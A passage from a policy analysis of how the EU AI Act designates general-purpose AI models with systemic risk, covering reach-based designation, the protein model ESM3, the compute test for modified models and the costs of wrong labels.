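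It is less clear when this company's duties would begin. Under the guidelines, the duties apply as soon as a model has high-impact capabilities, but a designation under Annex XIII takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider. A fine for the period in between would be hard to defend if the provider had relied on the Commission's statement that it did not need to notify.

### A weaker model with many users

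Under Annex XIII, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. On a literal reading, a cloud platform with 10,000 business customers could meet this condition by offering a model that only 50 of them use. But the presumption covers only the reach criterion, so the Commission would still have to find that the model's impact was equivalent overall.

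In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) propose counting only the people who interact with a model directly. They would count someone who types questions into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article it wrote, because including such readers would make almost every internet user count towards every major model.

Companies that offer access to models and serve enough users would report monthly figures for each model. They would count registered users, the IP addresses of unregistered users, and API customers, leaving out anyone who made fewer than a set number of requests. The authority would add up the reports. Suppose a model has 3 million users through its developer's chatbot and 5,000 API customers, one of which runs a homework app with 2 million users. The API count excludes nearly all the app's users, but the app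 company reports them separately. The total is 5,005,000, which counts some people twice.

Röttger and colleagues reject downloads and surveys as substitutes because downloads do not show how many people use a model, and many ChatGPT users don't know which model is behind it. The study leaves open whether the Act allows the authority to demand the monthly reports.

They are mainly concerned about bias. A slight political slant may have little effect on one person but could shift public debate if millions of people use the model. They expect such harms to be less severe than those from frontier capabilities, but think these harms are almost certainly happening already. Most of the duties attached to the label could apply to bias, although protecting a model from theft would do little about it. A wider label would burden more providers and might strain the regulator.

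User numbers show how many people a bias could affect, but not whether the model is biased. The Commission should therefore look for evidence of a specific harm before designating a model because of its reach. A designation based on reach might also face a legal challenge, because Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, even though Recital 111 treats reach as an alternative to them. Röttger and colleagues expect a reach-based label to need regular reassessment, perhaps monthly, but Article 52(5) makes a designated provider wait six months before requesting one.

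### A specialised biology model

ESM3 designs proteins from partial information about their sequence, structure or function. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. It argues that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. These judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation, without measurements of how much ESM3 would help an attacker.

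The Commission would first have to show that ESM3 is general-purpose. Its best argument is recital 98, which attributes significant generality to models with at least a billion parameters that were trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (without human labels). The open version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Annex XIII also mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, so the legislators evidently expected the Act to cover some models that handle them.

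However, they may have been thinking of language models that can also read sequences. ESM3 also produces none of the kinds of output that the Commission's indicative test requires. The paper puts the open version above the test's 10^23 FLOP threshold, but the paper's own figures of 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens give only about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP by the standard formula.

The paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. The easiest remedy it proposes is for the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly, designate the model and, preferably, revise the guidelines. It also considers amending the Act so that the Commission could designate models that are not general-purpose. An amendment would take longer but would be easier to defend in court, because calling a protein model general-purpose stretches the term.

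### A modified model

When one company modifies another's model, the European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change in generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the cut-off is a third of 10^25 FLOP for models in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. A company that exceeds the cut-off when modifying a labelled model must notify the Commission, and the law presumes that the new model also has high-impact capabilities.

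The one-third compute test can miss large changes. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with further training that used about 25% of the compute already spent on V3 (roughly 20% of R1's total), and the score on the Epoch index rose by 6.6 points. If a different company had done the same work, it would have stayed below the one-third threshold. Because the test is only indicative, the Commission could still treat that company as a provider, but it would have to argue that the change was significant.

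*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models* bases the decision on how the model's behaviour has changed, which is closer to what the Commission wants to know. A tester could run the same tests on the original and modified models, then decide whether the difference was large enough to matter.

Behavioural tests take more work than looking up a compute figure, and most small modifications change little. The Commission could keep the compute rule for ordinary cases and ask for tests when it has a specific reason, such as a large jump in benchmark scores. The modifier is usually best placed to run them, at least if it has access to both the original and modified versions.

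### The cost of a wrong label

An unnecessary label costs the provider money and takes up the regulator's time. A missing label can leave a dangerous model without the required evaluations and security. In purely financial terms, the label is worth applying when

p × B > C

where p is the probability that the model deserves the label, B is the average harm that the duties would prevent if it does, and C is the cost of the duties. Suppose the duties cost €5 million and would prevent a tenth of the risk of a €100 billion disaster. The required probability then depends on how likely a disaster would be with a model that deserves the label:

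| Chance of disaster | Average harm prevented | Probability needed to justify the label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | €100 million | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | €10 million | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | €1 million | The cost is never justified |

The figures are invented, but they show why people who agree about a model's test results can still disagree about the standard of proof. Someone who takes catastrophic risk seriously should accept the label on fairly weak evidence. An unnecessary label is also easier to correct than a missing one, since the Commission can remove a label but nobody can recall an open-weight model.

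Cheaper measures need less evidence. If a €500,000 evaluation provided half the benefit in the middle row, it would be worth ordering at a probability of 10%. "Reason to suspect" is therefore a sensible standard for an alert that leads to testing. Designation brings all the duties at once, so the Commission should normally have to show that a model more likely than not meets the criteria. Forcing a model off the market would need even stronger evidence, because it would also deprive users of the model's benefits.

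The "manifestly" standard is harder to justify for models above the compute threshold, since the presumption may already be wrong for most of them. But providers of models far behind the leaders should be able to meet the standard easily. It mainly affects models just behind the leading group, where an unnecessary label does less harm because these models are almost as capable as the ones that warrant it.

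Putting the burden on providers also makes sense because they have the model, the training records and the unpublished test results. Providers below the compute threshold have the same kinds of information, but in their case the Commission has to prove that the label applies. The Commission could partly make up for having less information by asking providers of models just below the threshold for benchmark results, without presuming that their models deserve the label.
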